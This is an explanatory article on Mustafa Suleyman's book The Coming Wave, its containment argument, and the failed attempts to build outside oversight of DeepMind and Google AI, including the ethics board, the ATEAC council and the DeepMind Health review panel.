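# Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave and the attempts at ethics oversight of DeepMind

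## What does The Coming Wave argue, and who is its author?

*The Coming Wave*, published in September 2023, is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the engineering of new or altered organisms. Its author, Mustafa Suleyman, is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He wrote it with Michael Bhaskar, a British writer and publisher. Suleyman argues that both technologies will spread widely, that they could do enough harm to bring down states, and that people must find ways to contain them even though history gives little reason to expect success. He also describes his failed attempts, over roughly a decade at DeepMind and Google, to put AI work under outside oversight.

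Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Google bought the company in 2014. He moved to a policy post at Google at the end of 2019 and left in 2022 to co-found Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. He was running Inflection when the book appeared. In March 2024 he became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a post his website still listed in December 2026. He admits in the book to a bias about how much AI matters. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, in the month the book appeared, he argued against the free release of powerful future models and conceded that this position suited his own business.

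Bhaskar's contribution is harder to measure. The title page puts "with" before his name, he and Suleyman share the copyright, and *AI's Wave*, a review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in Issues in Science and Technology, describes his part as assistance. The "I" in the text is always Suleyman, and the memories of DeepMind are his.

The Bodley Head published the hardback in Britain, and Crown published it in the United States. Its subtitle was "Technology, Power, and the Twenty-First Century's Greatest Dilemma". Penguin dates the Vintage paperback to 8 October 2024, and Crown's American paperback followed on 1 April 2025. The paperback has a new subtitle, "AI, Power and Our Future", and a new afterword of about eight pages, which reviewers of the hardback had not seen.

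### The argument

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue from history that almost every foundational technology has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. They define a wave as the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built around a new general-purpose technology. According to a review from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, they count 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, with a 25th now under way. People have tried to stop some technologies, but the attempts listed in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a wiki page that paraphrases the book, all failed in the long run: resistance to the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device), and the general refusal of foreign technology in seventeenth-century Japan.

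Inventors also lose control of what others do with their inventions. In a passage that Rowe (2025) reprinted in *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman gives the example of Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most people wanted to use it for music. He adds that the makers of refrigerators did not set out to damage the ozone layer. Technologies tend to spread widely and to have effects that nobody can predict or control, and Suleyman calls these two tendencies together the *containment problem*. He defines *containment* as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially even close down a technology. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) pointed out that during the Cold War the word was the byword for the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion.

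The historical step is weaker than it looks. Mitcham and Fuchs expect professional historians of technology to find the wave metaphor simplistic. Also, if a technology has to spread across the world to count as a wave, a list of waves will include only technologies that spread, so we can't use the list to judge how often societies have quietly dropped or confined one. The failed bans are better evidence, though there are only a handful of them.

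Suleyman argues that four features make this wave harder to contain than earlier ones. *Asymmetry* means a small group can do disproportionate harm, as it might by using a drone swarm against a conventional army. *Hyper-evolution* means development runs at the speed of software, even for physical products, because engineers can test designs in simulation before they build anything. *Omni-use* is a stronger form of "dual use", the older term for technologies with both civilian and military applications, and means a general tool has too many uses to list in advance. *Autonomy* means a system can act without a person approving each step.

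These are matters of degree, and Suleyman (2023) turned them into questions to ask of any technology in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book. A nuclear weapon has one purpose and a computer has many, so the computer is harder to contain. Fighter jets never became cheap the way transistors did. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerants that harmed the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. AI is hard to contain by most of these measures, though one is more favourable for now because the chips it runs on require specialised machines and knowledge that exist in few places.

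In the opening chapter, Suleyman dwells on an example from biology. Shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, he attended a seminar on technological risk at an unnamed university. A professor with more than twenty years' experience showed the falling price of DNA synthesisers, machines that print strands of DNA to order. They cost a few tens of thousands of dollars; the lowest figure in the book is $25,000, according to Boston's chapter-by-chapter summary, also titled *The Coming Wave*. Someone with graduate training, or the patience to learn online, could soon use one to help make a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any in nature. The professor concluded that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people", or about one in eight of everyone alive.

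The number is a remark by one speaker, and Suleyman gives no calculation behind it. The price of the machine doesn't show how many people could also work out what to make, get it to function and survive long enough to release it. The fall in the price of reading DNA is better documented. By the book's figures, sequencing a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and under $1,000 in 2022, a millionfold drop, or a halving roughly every year. The price of writing DNA has fallen much more slowly; Boston's summary puts it at a tenth of what it was a decade earlier. The book has firmer figures for accidents, citing a 2014 American risk assessment that put the chance of a major laboratory leak over ten years at 91%, and the chance of a resulting pandemic at 27%.

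Suleyman's argument is about tail risk, meaning outcomes of low probability and enormous harm, so it does not require the billion deaths to be likely. To take an invented figure, a one-in-10,000 chance of a billion deaths equals 100,000 expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of spending on prevention. But the case for that spending depends on whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in ten million, and nothing in the seminar helps determine which.

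The audience's reaction struck Suleyman. People squirmed, then objected that such diseases must be hard to create, or that someone could surely lock down the databases and secure the hardware. Then they all went out for pizza, Suleyman included. He had met the same response some years earlier, when he told about a dozen technology founders and executives that AI would put large numbers of people out of work. His last slide showed the townspeople of *The Simpsons* with clubs and torches, and he warned that "the pitchforks are coming". His listeners were unmoved. He calls this response *pessimism aversion*, a tendency to ignore, downplay or reject accounts that seem too negative, and he thinks it is strongest among elites.

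"Pessimism aversion" is a fair description of a common reaction, but it is risky to use in an argument. The objections at the seminar were partly technical, and some may have been correct. Suleyman reports them as symptoms and does not answer them there. A reader's doubts about the billion figure could be classed as pessimism aversion too, although Suleyman writes that he wants nothing more than to be proven wrong.

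Suleyman then turns to incentives. States compete with one another, companies expect very large profits, and researchers publish openly. Boston's summary repeats two forecasts from the book, PwC's that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 and McKinsey's that biotechnology will add $4 trillion. Suleyman expects gains of that size to keep many actors going whatever the rules are. Each government wants to restrain the technology but also to have it before its rivals do, or as he puts it, "Advantage and control point in opposing directions."

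Suleyman regards the nation-state as the most important actor in containing technology, but he also expects the coming wave to weaken it. He describes a *grand bargain* in which citizens grant the state a monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return. The bargain is already under strain, and he thinks the wave will add cyberattacks, convincing fake video, lost jobs and laboratory accidents. He expects some power to shift to small groups and some to giant companies and authoritarian governments. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review also titled *The Coming Wave*, agree with him about the problem but not the solution. They argue that if almost anyone will eventually be able to use these technologies, no single state can contain them, and states would have to give up some sovereignty to cooperate.

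This leads to what Suleyman calls the *dilemma*, the growing likelihood that both new technologies and their absence could end in catastrophe or dystopia. If the technologies spread freely, somebody sooner or later does something terrible with them. A government that tries to rule this out may have to watch everyone all the time. If societies give up the technologies altogether, he argues, they lose the means to deal with climate change and ageing populations, and stagnant societies tend to collapse. The *narrow path* is a possible balance between openness and closure that avoids all these outcomes.

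The claim about stagnation has the least support. Suleyman's evidence concerns whole civilisations that ran into limits, and it is weak evidence about what would happen if governments delayed one line of research by five or ten years. His third step towards containment is to slow development by controlling scarce inputs such as chips. So he must think some delay is safe, and he disagrees with people who want a pause about how much is safe.

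### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". About 220 pages separate them, and the ten steps that follow take up about forty. Suleyman means "must" in the practical sense. As a logical claim, the second title would contradict the first or be wishful thinking, because needing containment does not make it possible. His argument is that if the dilemma is real, every course without containment ends badly, so it is sensible to work on containment even at poor odds.

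The meaning of "containment" also loosens over the course of the book. In the glossary, it includes the power to close a technology down, which the history chapters suggest societies almost never manage for long. In the later extract, Suleyman warns against imagining a "magic box" and asks the reader to think instead of guardrails that operate at several levels and are strong enough, in theory, to stop a runaway catastrophe. Guardrails can work partially. Suleyman counts nuclear weapons among the most contained technologies in history, yet they have spread to several states and could still reach a terrorist. It is consistent to say that full containment is out of reach but a good deal of partial containment is possible, though partial containment may be too little against a threat where a single failure could cause catastrophe.

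Suleyman thinks regulation is essential but insufficient. Regulators prepare for things they can anticipate, and laws do not stop determined criminals or remove the strategic reasons for building a technology. His ten steps, in chapter 14, therefore involve engineers, companies and the public as well as government. This is also why the book returns to DeepMind, whose founding appears in chapter 1. Mitcham and Fuchs discuss Suleyman's recollections of building ethics and safety into DeepMind under the fourth and fifth steps, in which he asks critics to become builders and companies to combine profit with a wider purpose. The failed oversight attempts appear to belong to the fifth, "Businesses: Profit + Purpose".

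### Who controls a company

Those attempts turned on who could overrule whom, and that is a question of company law.

In an ordinary company, the board of directors is in charge. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and major contracts, and can hold back a product. The shareholders own the company and choose the directors. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, holders of 5% of the votes can demand a meeting, a simple majority can remove a director, and a three-quarters majority can rewrite the articles of association, the company's constitution. Shareholders do not normally give day-to-day orders, and they cannot insist on the highest possible profit. Directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders, while considering employees, the community and the environment. But they owe that duty to the company, so an outsider who thinks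 the board has neglected safety cannot sue under it.

DeepMind has been a wholly owned subsidiary since 2014, first of Google and then of Alphabet, the parent company Google created in 2015. Its owner therefore has all the shareholder votes. A DeepMind board could refuse the owner something only while the owner left that board in place, or if the owner had bound itself by contract.

An advisory body has less power still. It can make recommendations, and its members can embarrass the company by resigning, but the directors may ignore or abolish it. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Google's 2019 external advisory council had no legal power to block a technology or to investigate beyond its remit, and that it depended on what the company showed it. An oversight body's legal power has to come from something a court would enforce: a clause in the company's articles that reserves certain decisions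 to the body, a special share with a veto, a contract such as a sale agreement, or a statute. Someone must also have the right to go to court and be willing to do so.

A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company is wound up with debts. Charities and clubs commonly use the form, and their articles usually forbid them to pay out profits. Nobody can take over such a company by buying shares. The members control it, so a great deal depends on who they are and who admits new ones. However, the company cannot raise money by selling shares or reward staff with them, which is a serious handicap for an AI laboratory with large computing bills, unless a backer will fund it without owning any of it.

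A public benefit corporation, a form that Delaware introduced in 2013 and many other American states also offer, still has shareholders. Its charter names a public purpose, and its directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others affected by the company's conduct. This protects directors who give up some profit for that purpose, but does much less to force them to do so. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how the directors strike the balance, and shareholders still elect the board.

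## What oversight did Suleyman try to build, and why does he say it failed?

Suleyman says he spent a huge amount of his ten years at DeepMind trying to make outside oversight part of how the company worked. His reason, given in the extract from the book, is that replicating human intelligence would be "a seismic shift for humanity", not ordinary profitable business. In the September 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed three attempts with the host, Rob Wiblin. Two of them, an ethics and safety board and then a new legal form called a *global interest company*, concerned DeepMind itself. The other was an external advisory council for Google as a whole.

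### The board and the global interest company

DeepMind's founders made the ethics and safety board a condition of the 2014 sale to Google. Suleyman called it a first step towards involving a broader public, but he did not tell Wiblin who sat on it, what it could decide or how it ended. Outsiders knew very little about the board. On 27 March 2019, five years after the sale, Forbes ran a headline saying that the "mysterious" board was still a secret. Currier (2019) reposted the headline in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*. A secret board can still influence a company, but its members cannot put much pressure on it by resigning if nobody outside knows who they are.

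After that, Suleyman says, the founders tried to spin DeepMind out as a global interest company. As a company limited by guarantee, it would have had no shareholders. Its charter would have given it an ethics and safety mission for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at all cognitive tasks. The law would have required it to consider everyone with an interest in its decisions, and it could have spent "vast amounts" of its income on scientific and social purposes.

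The lack of shares is probably the most important part of this design, because without them Alphabet would have lost its power to overrule DeepMind's board. It would have had only a member's votes, if it was a member at all. The duty to stakeholders is weaker than it sounds, because directors can consider a group's interests and then decide against them. The safety mission would have depended on whether anyone had the right to sue the directors for neglecting it.

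Suleyman did not tell Wiblin who the members would have been, who would have chosen them, or who would have paid for the research. Alphabet had bought DeepMind outright and would have been giving up a valuable asset, perhaps while continuing to fund it. "In a way DeepMind was never independent," Suleyman said. By his account, Alphabet backed out after seeing what happened to the advisory council, and DeepMind eventually became fully part of Google.

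### The external advisory council

The council grew partly out of protests by Google employees in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse images with AI, which could have made drone strikes more accurate. Google responded by saying it would not renew the contract and by publishing a set of AI Principles (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). Suleyman says that he and his colleagues spent two years getting the council started, so his efforts would have begun before those protests.

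Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, named eight members: five academics, two think tank presidents and the chief executive of a technology company. They were to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The work was unpaid, according to Futurism. Walker gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples of topics they would discuss. He did not mention DeepMind or AGI, so the council's job differed from the one DeepMind's founders intended for the ethics and safety board.

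Suleyman concedes that the council could only advise, and only on what Google chose to show it, but he still thought it was a significant step. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, one of its members, described its role similarly. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) insisted that the council was not an ethics board and that nobody had meant it to have executive control of Google.

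Bryson also says that Google had drafted a policy on face recognition and wanted the council to "stress test" it at its first meeting. The members were going to spend a whole day on it, at least a quarter of all the time Google expected from them. Bryson wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of identifying people, such as by posture, laughter or the way they hold a pen. That advice could have been useful, but Google would have chosen the question and written the policy, and it could have ignored the answer.

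Most of the objections concerned Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank. She had campaigned on Twitter against the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, and had called it "anything but equality" (CNN, 2019). Some employees also objected to Dyan Gibbens, whose company, Trumbull, developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. She had earlier managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, a US Air Force drone, according to the biographies Google (2019) issued with the announcement. Google had put her on the council less than a year after the protests over Maven.

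On 1 April a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter demanding James's removal. Boing Boing's *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation* (2019) quotes the group's argument that her appointment "elevates and endorses her views". According to the letter, the person who took credit for appointing James had defended the choice as ensuring "diversity of thought". The group called this a weaponisation of the language of diversity.

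The employees also made an argument about AI itself. In a passage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, they wrote that the potential harms of AI "follow historical patterns of discrimination and exclusion". They wanted representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of decisions. Some AI systems had misidentified transgender people, and one of the employees who worked on the letter told MIT Technology Review, for *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019), that AI fails for the same groups that Heritage's policies would harm. So the employees not only found James's views offensive but also thought she was the wrong person to judge who might get hurt.

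James gave her account a week after the council closed, in a Washington Post article that Heritage republished, *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019). She wrote that employees had called her a bigot, though she was a 69-year-old black woman who had grown up fighting segregation. At twelve she had helped integrate a white school in Richmond, Virginia, where pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She had hoped to test her thinking against people who disagreed with her and regretted that the other members would never get to question her.

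She also wrote that Heritage relied on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach its audience, and was worried by reports that Google suppressed conservative voices. She took the invitation as a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of views fairly. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have chosen James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right, and noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump at about the same time. James's article is consistent with that suggestion but doesn't establish what Google intended.

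Both sides treated a seat on the council as a mark of approval, which is understandable because a seat gave its holder little else. The council made no important decisions, so James had none to influence with her vote. People would have had little basis for arguing about her effect on Google's products, but they could argue about what Google was endorsing as soon as it published the members' names.

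Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. Google announced the closure in an editor's note at the top of Walker's original post, explaining that the council could not function as the company wanted "in the current environment". It promised to find different ways of getting outside opinions.

### Checking his numbers

Suleyman told Wiblin that the council had nine members and lost half of them within a week, as three stood down and James eventually did too. Google named eight members. Four departures would be half of eight, so perhaps he remembered the proportion correctly but not the total.

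The departures are harder to confirm. Reporters named only one member as leaving, Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who announced on 30 March that he would not take up his place. He said the council was not "the right forum" for him and, Kowitt reports, declined to explain further. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) describes Bryson and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi as still on the council when it closed. James, who wrote that Google disbanded the council, did not mention resigning.

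The published evidence suggests that Google shut down the council while most of its members were still on it, although Futurism and Boing Boing referred to resignations in the plural. They named no one beyond Acquisti, but other members may have withdrawn privately. Suleyman describes the council as having already fallen apart, which makes Google's decision look more forced than it may have been.

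He also places the campaign mainly outside the company, among people on Twitter and on university campuses, but most of those who signed the letter were Google employees. MIT Technology Review reported that 855 employees and 143 other people had signed by the early evening of 1 April. Common Dreams (2019) reported the organisers' final count as more than 2,300 employees and over 300 outside supporters. Liz Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed, told Kowitt that staff had been asking Google to include employees and marginalised people in its discussions of AI. Some of the protesters wanted more oversight than the council offered, and wanted to take part in it.

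### What the members thought went wrong

Floridi joined the council without knowing who else would be on it. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes him calling the invitation to James "a grave error" and saying that Google had misjudged what it means to have representative views. He recommended that Google remove her. He did not resign, because he wanted to try to make a difference first.

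Bryson thought the mix of people was good. Google had told her it wanted members who knew things its staff did not, would say exactly what they thought, and could listen and change their minds. No member was meant to represent a group. She was disappointed that Google could not explain its choice when people attacked it. She had expected the company to defend the decision or correct it, and had found it "incredible" when people told her that Google would simply bail out.

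The journalist Kelsey Piper, who broke the news of the closure in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019), criticised the board's design. In passages that Boing Boing reprinted, she suggested that a better board might meet more often and involve more people with a stake in the outcome. It would publish specific recommendations, and Google would say whether it had followed them and why. These changes would not require a veto, but they would show outsiders when the company had ignored advice, which a summary of discussions might not.

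### Why he thinks the attempts failed

Suleyman's most general explanation is that people in power do not want oversight. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he told Wiblin. He thinks Google is fairly well-intentioned but works like a traditional bureaucracy.

Suleyman puts more weight on the politics of the time in his account of the council. He says Google set it up when "cancel culture was at its absolute peak", and he calls the campaign against James a travesty, although he describes her past remarks about gay and transgender people as quite serious. He says the company's managers then asked why they were bothering with outside oversight at all.

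These explanations differ on whether the protest gave a reluctant Google an excuse to stop or destroyed something worthwhile that Google was willing to support. The way the council ended suggests that Google's commitment was weak at best. Google could have removed James, as Floridi advised, or kept her and defended the choice. It could also have replaced whoever left and held the April meeting a few months late. A company that had spent two years on the project and thought it important would probably have tried one of these before giving up. The protest explains the timing, and the council's lack of legal standing made it easy to close.

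Suleyman says Alphabet "got cold feet" about the global interest company after watching the council collapse. As he reconstructs their reasoning, Alphabet's leaders expected the same thing to happen to an independent DeepMind and saw no reason to risk it. The comparison isn't very close, because a few sentences on a blog were enough to close the council, while a company limited by guarantee is a separate legal entity that would survive a campaign against one of its directors. This may have made the plan look worse to Alphabet, which could not have stopped a damaging row by dismissing the people involved. If so, its real objection was to losing control, and the council only provided an example.

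Suleyman names nobody at Alphabet who gave this reason. The explanation also depends on the plan still being possible in April 2019, which he does not establish in the interview.

### Who would have to share power

Wiblin thought people could reasonably complain that the staff of AI laboratories, a tiny and unusual part of humanity, may make decisions of historic importance. But bringing in the general public, even if only from outside the big cities of Britain and the United States, would give influence to people whose views Google's staff would probably find more offensive than James's. If staff would not accept this, he thought, wider representation was not going to happen.

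Suleyman agreed. He estimated that roughly 40% of Americans think trans rights are moving too quickly, 30% would make abortion illegal and a little over 30% oppose gay marriage. He said people have to learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with, including China and the Taliban.

Wiblin's point is a good one if an oversight body is meant to reflect what people believe. The employees who wrote the letter instead wanted such a body to include the people most likely to be harmed. It could do that without matching the spread of public opinion, much as a hospital might consult patients with a particular disease. The council would have been a poor test of either kind of representation, because its five professors, two think-tank presidents and one chief executive were not a cross-section of any public, and according to Bryson, Google did not intend them to be.

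The two aims can still conflict. Some of the people most exposed to AI's harms will hold views that Google's employees dislike. Any selection rule that excludes these people lets employees veto their own overseers.

### "I'm really stuck"

When Wiblin asked for a realistic next step, Suleyman replied, "Well, I'm really stuck." He had supported proposals to give academics more access to AI models so they could audit the models' size and capabilities or do *red teaming*, deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. But he worried that a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher might well take a job at a commercial lab within a few years and carry what they had learned to a competitor.

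He preferred the idea of having penetration testers test AI models, which he had discussed with Jen Easterly, then head of the US government's cybersecurity agency. Companies already hire these consultants to try to break into their computer systems. Penetration-testing firms depend on keeping secrets, and many of their staff have long held security clearances, but they could still state publicly whether an AI company met a given standard.

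DeepMind had also tried a more informal arrangement, in which Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on existential risk, visited almost every week for years. Suleyman thought highly of Ord but was unsure how much effect the visits had, and did not consider them a practical form of oversight.

Professional testers might well find dangers that the council's eight members would have missed. But they would check a company against standards that someone else had set, and would have no say in whether it should build the system. The plan addresses leaks and technical skill, but Wiblin had asked how a broader range of people could take part.

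Suleyman had meanwhile made his own company, Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation. He told Axios that he and other AI leaders had set up such companies to experiment with incentives and governance. The form let Inflection raise over a billion dollars from investors, but the company still had shareholders, whereas the global interest company would have had none.

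## Does the outside record support Suleyman's account?

Other accounts support Suleyman's claims that DeepMind's founders pressed for outside oversight for years and that Alphabet ended the effort. But they don't fit his explanation that Alphabet became reluctant after the external advisory council collapsed in April 2019. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had already objected to the founders' plans in November 2016.

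The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine* by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby (2026), a history of DeepMind told through the life of Demis Hassabis. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and Hassabis spoke at a London launch event for the book, according to *Forget the chatbot wars* by Ahmed (2026), who attended. Because Hassabis and Suleyman are now estranged, this involvement is a reason for caution where their memories differ. But Mallaby also drew on Suleyman himself and on rivals such as Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book, says Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board but lacked the political skill to succeed. The reviewer thought much more highly of Suleyman after reading the book, which would be odd if Mallaby had simply taken Hassabis's side. Mallaby's dates and sums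 are probably more reliable than his account of people's motives.

### The contract and the SpaceX meeting

Hal Hodson revealed in *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 article for The Economist's 1843 magazine, that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract in 2014 called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever built any. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

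This board rested on a contract, which made it much stronger on paper than Google's advisory council. But its main power concerned AGI, which did not exist, and the two sides could have disagreed about whether a system qualified. To enforce the agreement, DeepMind might have had to sue its parent company. The founders also sat on the board, so it was partly overseeing itself.

The board's August 2015 meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was a failure. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans, then backed OpenAI, a rival laboratory that launched that December. In a passage reprinted in *Book review*, Mallaby writes that they had "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis.

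That is how the episode looked to Hassabis. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and, by Mallaby's account, was still bitter that the founders had turned him down, so he might have started a competitor anyway. Still, the meeting showed that expert oversight was difficult in practice, because the outsiders who understood AI well enough to judge DeepMind's plans, and were rich enough not to depend on Google, could also fund a rival. When Suleyman worried in 2023 that academic auditors might take what they learned to a competitor, he had already seen something similar happen with members of his own board.

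### Six years of talks

The founders next tried to change how DeepMind itself was governed. They proposed what became known as the 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Five votes make a majority of nine, so either company would have needed two of the independents to win a disputed vote. A lot would therefore have depended on who chose the independents, and on Alphabet promising not to remove directors it disliked.

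The talks produced a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal, in 2016. Pichai objected that November. He ran Google but not yet Alphabet, where Larry Page was chief executive. Hodson describes Page as sympathetic to DeepMind and the nearest thing Hassabis had to a boss. *Book review* notes significant tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017 and says Pichai sounds rather short-sighted about what AI could become.

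The founders also planned to raise $5 billion, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it despite the ill feeling over OpenAI. Google had paid about $600 million for DeepMind, and Hodson reports that the company lost £282 million (roughly $370 million) in 2017. Hoffman's money would have covered less than three years of losses at that rate. Outside funding could have given the founders more leverage, but Alphabet would still have had to agree to let DeepMind leave.

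In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff about the planned separation at a gathering in Aviemore, Scotland. The announcement was premature, because Alphabet had not made a binding commitment. A further term sheet in 2018 provided for $15 billion over ten years, but that deal collapsed too. The $1.5 billion a year was about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss, which gives some idea of how much an independent laboratory was expected to cost.

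Alphabet called off the negotiations in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They instead got an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives, although the founders had sought a check on Google's control of their technology in 2014.

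### Did Alphabet get cold feet?

Pichai objected 29 months before Google closed the advisory council, so the council's failure can't have started the resistance. It may have helped end the plan, but the talks continued for two years after the row over Kay Coles James.

A change in Alphabet's leadership may better explain why it withdrew. In December 2019 Pichai, a known opponent of the plan, replaced Page, DeepMind's most useful ally, as Alphabet's chief executive. Cost was also a problem. Hodson wrote in March 2019, before Google had announced the council, that AI researchers were privately wondering whether Ruth Porat, Alphabet's cost-cutting finance chief, would turn her attention to DeepMind. None of this proves why Alphabet withdrew, but these are possible reasons that don't depend on the council.

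Suleyman's wording is also ambiguous. He told 80,000 Hours that Alphabet got cold feet when it "saw what happened with that board", shortly after he had mentioned the ethics and safety board of 2014. That board would fit the dates much better, since the SpaceX meeting failed in August 2015, OpenAI appeared four months later, and Pichai objected the following year. But the rest of the answer suggests that he meant the advisory council, because he says Alphabet called the affair "totally nuts", and he had just described Google's reaction to the campaign against James in much the same way. He may have confused the two failures in memory.

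Suleyman was also further from the talks by the time they ended. Fortune (2019) carried a Bloomberg report in August 2019 that DeepMind had placed him on leave; the company said he was taking time out. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* recounts that staff had complained of an aggressive management style, and an investigation that year found against him. He acknowledged mistakes in an interview with Hoffman, released when Suleyman joined Hoffman's investment firm, Greylock, in 2022.

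The complaints concerned how Suleyman treated people. They don't make his proposals for oversight worse, though they may well have made him a less effective advocate for them. They also matter for his testimony, since he moved to Google at the end of 2019 and was not at DeepMind for about the last sixteen months of negotiation. He may have heard about the final decision from colleagues, but he wasn't one of DeepMind's leaders when Alphabet made it.

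### The Independent Review Panel

One of Suleyman's experiments did operate for more than two years and publish its findings. He recruited nine outsiders to scrutinise DeepMind Health, the medical division he led, which began in February 2016.

The division needed scrutiny. In October and November 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients. DeepMind wanted them to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of sudden kidney damage. Streams used a standard National Health Service formula and no AI. The original agreement was between the trust and Google UK, and the parties replaced it in November 2016 after critical press coverage.

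The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) wrote in its first annual report that its members signed no secrecy agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They set their own agenda, and their only obligation was to publish a report each year. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to hire staff and experts of their choice, and covered the difference when they spent £59,315. Suleyman wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us". In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies that handle sensitive data to do the same.

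The panel used this freedom to hire a security firm, which found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity. It also paid for a legal opinion on the Royal Free data. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had only processed the records on the hospital's behalf, and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence.

The day before the panel published, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* contrasted the two conclusions, but they were compatible, because both the panel and the regulator held the hospital responsible for the data. The review's weakness was that the panel, having established that the legal duty was the hospital's, declined to comment further on data protection, even though DeepMind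 had received far more data than it needed to test an app. DeepMind criticised itself more than the panel did, admitting that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and had not thought enough about being accountable to patients.

By its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) could point to some results. DeepMind had set up a patient group, published more of its hospital contracts and changed an ambiguous button in Streams. The panel called DeepMind's progress on public engagement a radical transformation, but complained that the company still explained its relationship with Google poorly and had no clear business model. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, Dominic King (2018) replied for the company that the panel's robust challenges "make us better".

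In its second report, the panel also asked its most important question, which was whether DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do. The panel recommended finding ways to make public commitments hold even after a change of leadership or a decision by the owner. Five months later, in November 2018, Google announced that it was absorbing the division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, Hodson found, and the panel ended. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's products or services. DeepMind said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that the data would not be available to other Google products.

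Mike Bracken, one of the original nine members, had left well before then. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that he resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, the panel's chair, argued that its freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than a board seat would have been.

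Huppert has a good case on scrutiny, because a non-executive director can vote but owes the company confidentiality, and so could not have published the warning about Alphabet. Bracken was right about control. Under terms the panel accepted in 2018, Suleyman, as DeepMind's head of applied AI, had the final say over new members. The panel did its assigned job well enough to identify how its work would be undone, but it had no means of stopping Google.

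### Influence instead of structure

In 2024 and 2025, Hassabis and Suleyman both said the negotiations had been futile. Each had come to trust his personal influence inside a large company, Hassabis at Google and Suleyman at Microsoft.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the failure of the talks. The founders learned that they could not persuade an owner to give up control of a company it had already bought, but nobody got to test whether a legally independent DeepMind would have behaved better. Influence also has its own weakness, since it depends on keeping the job and on the employer continuing to listen.

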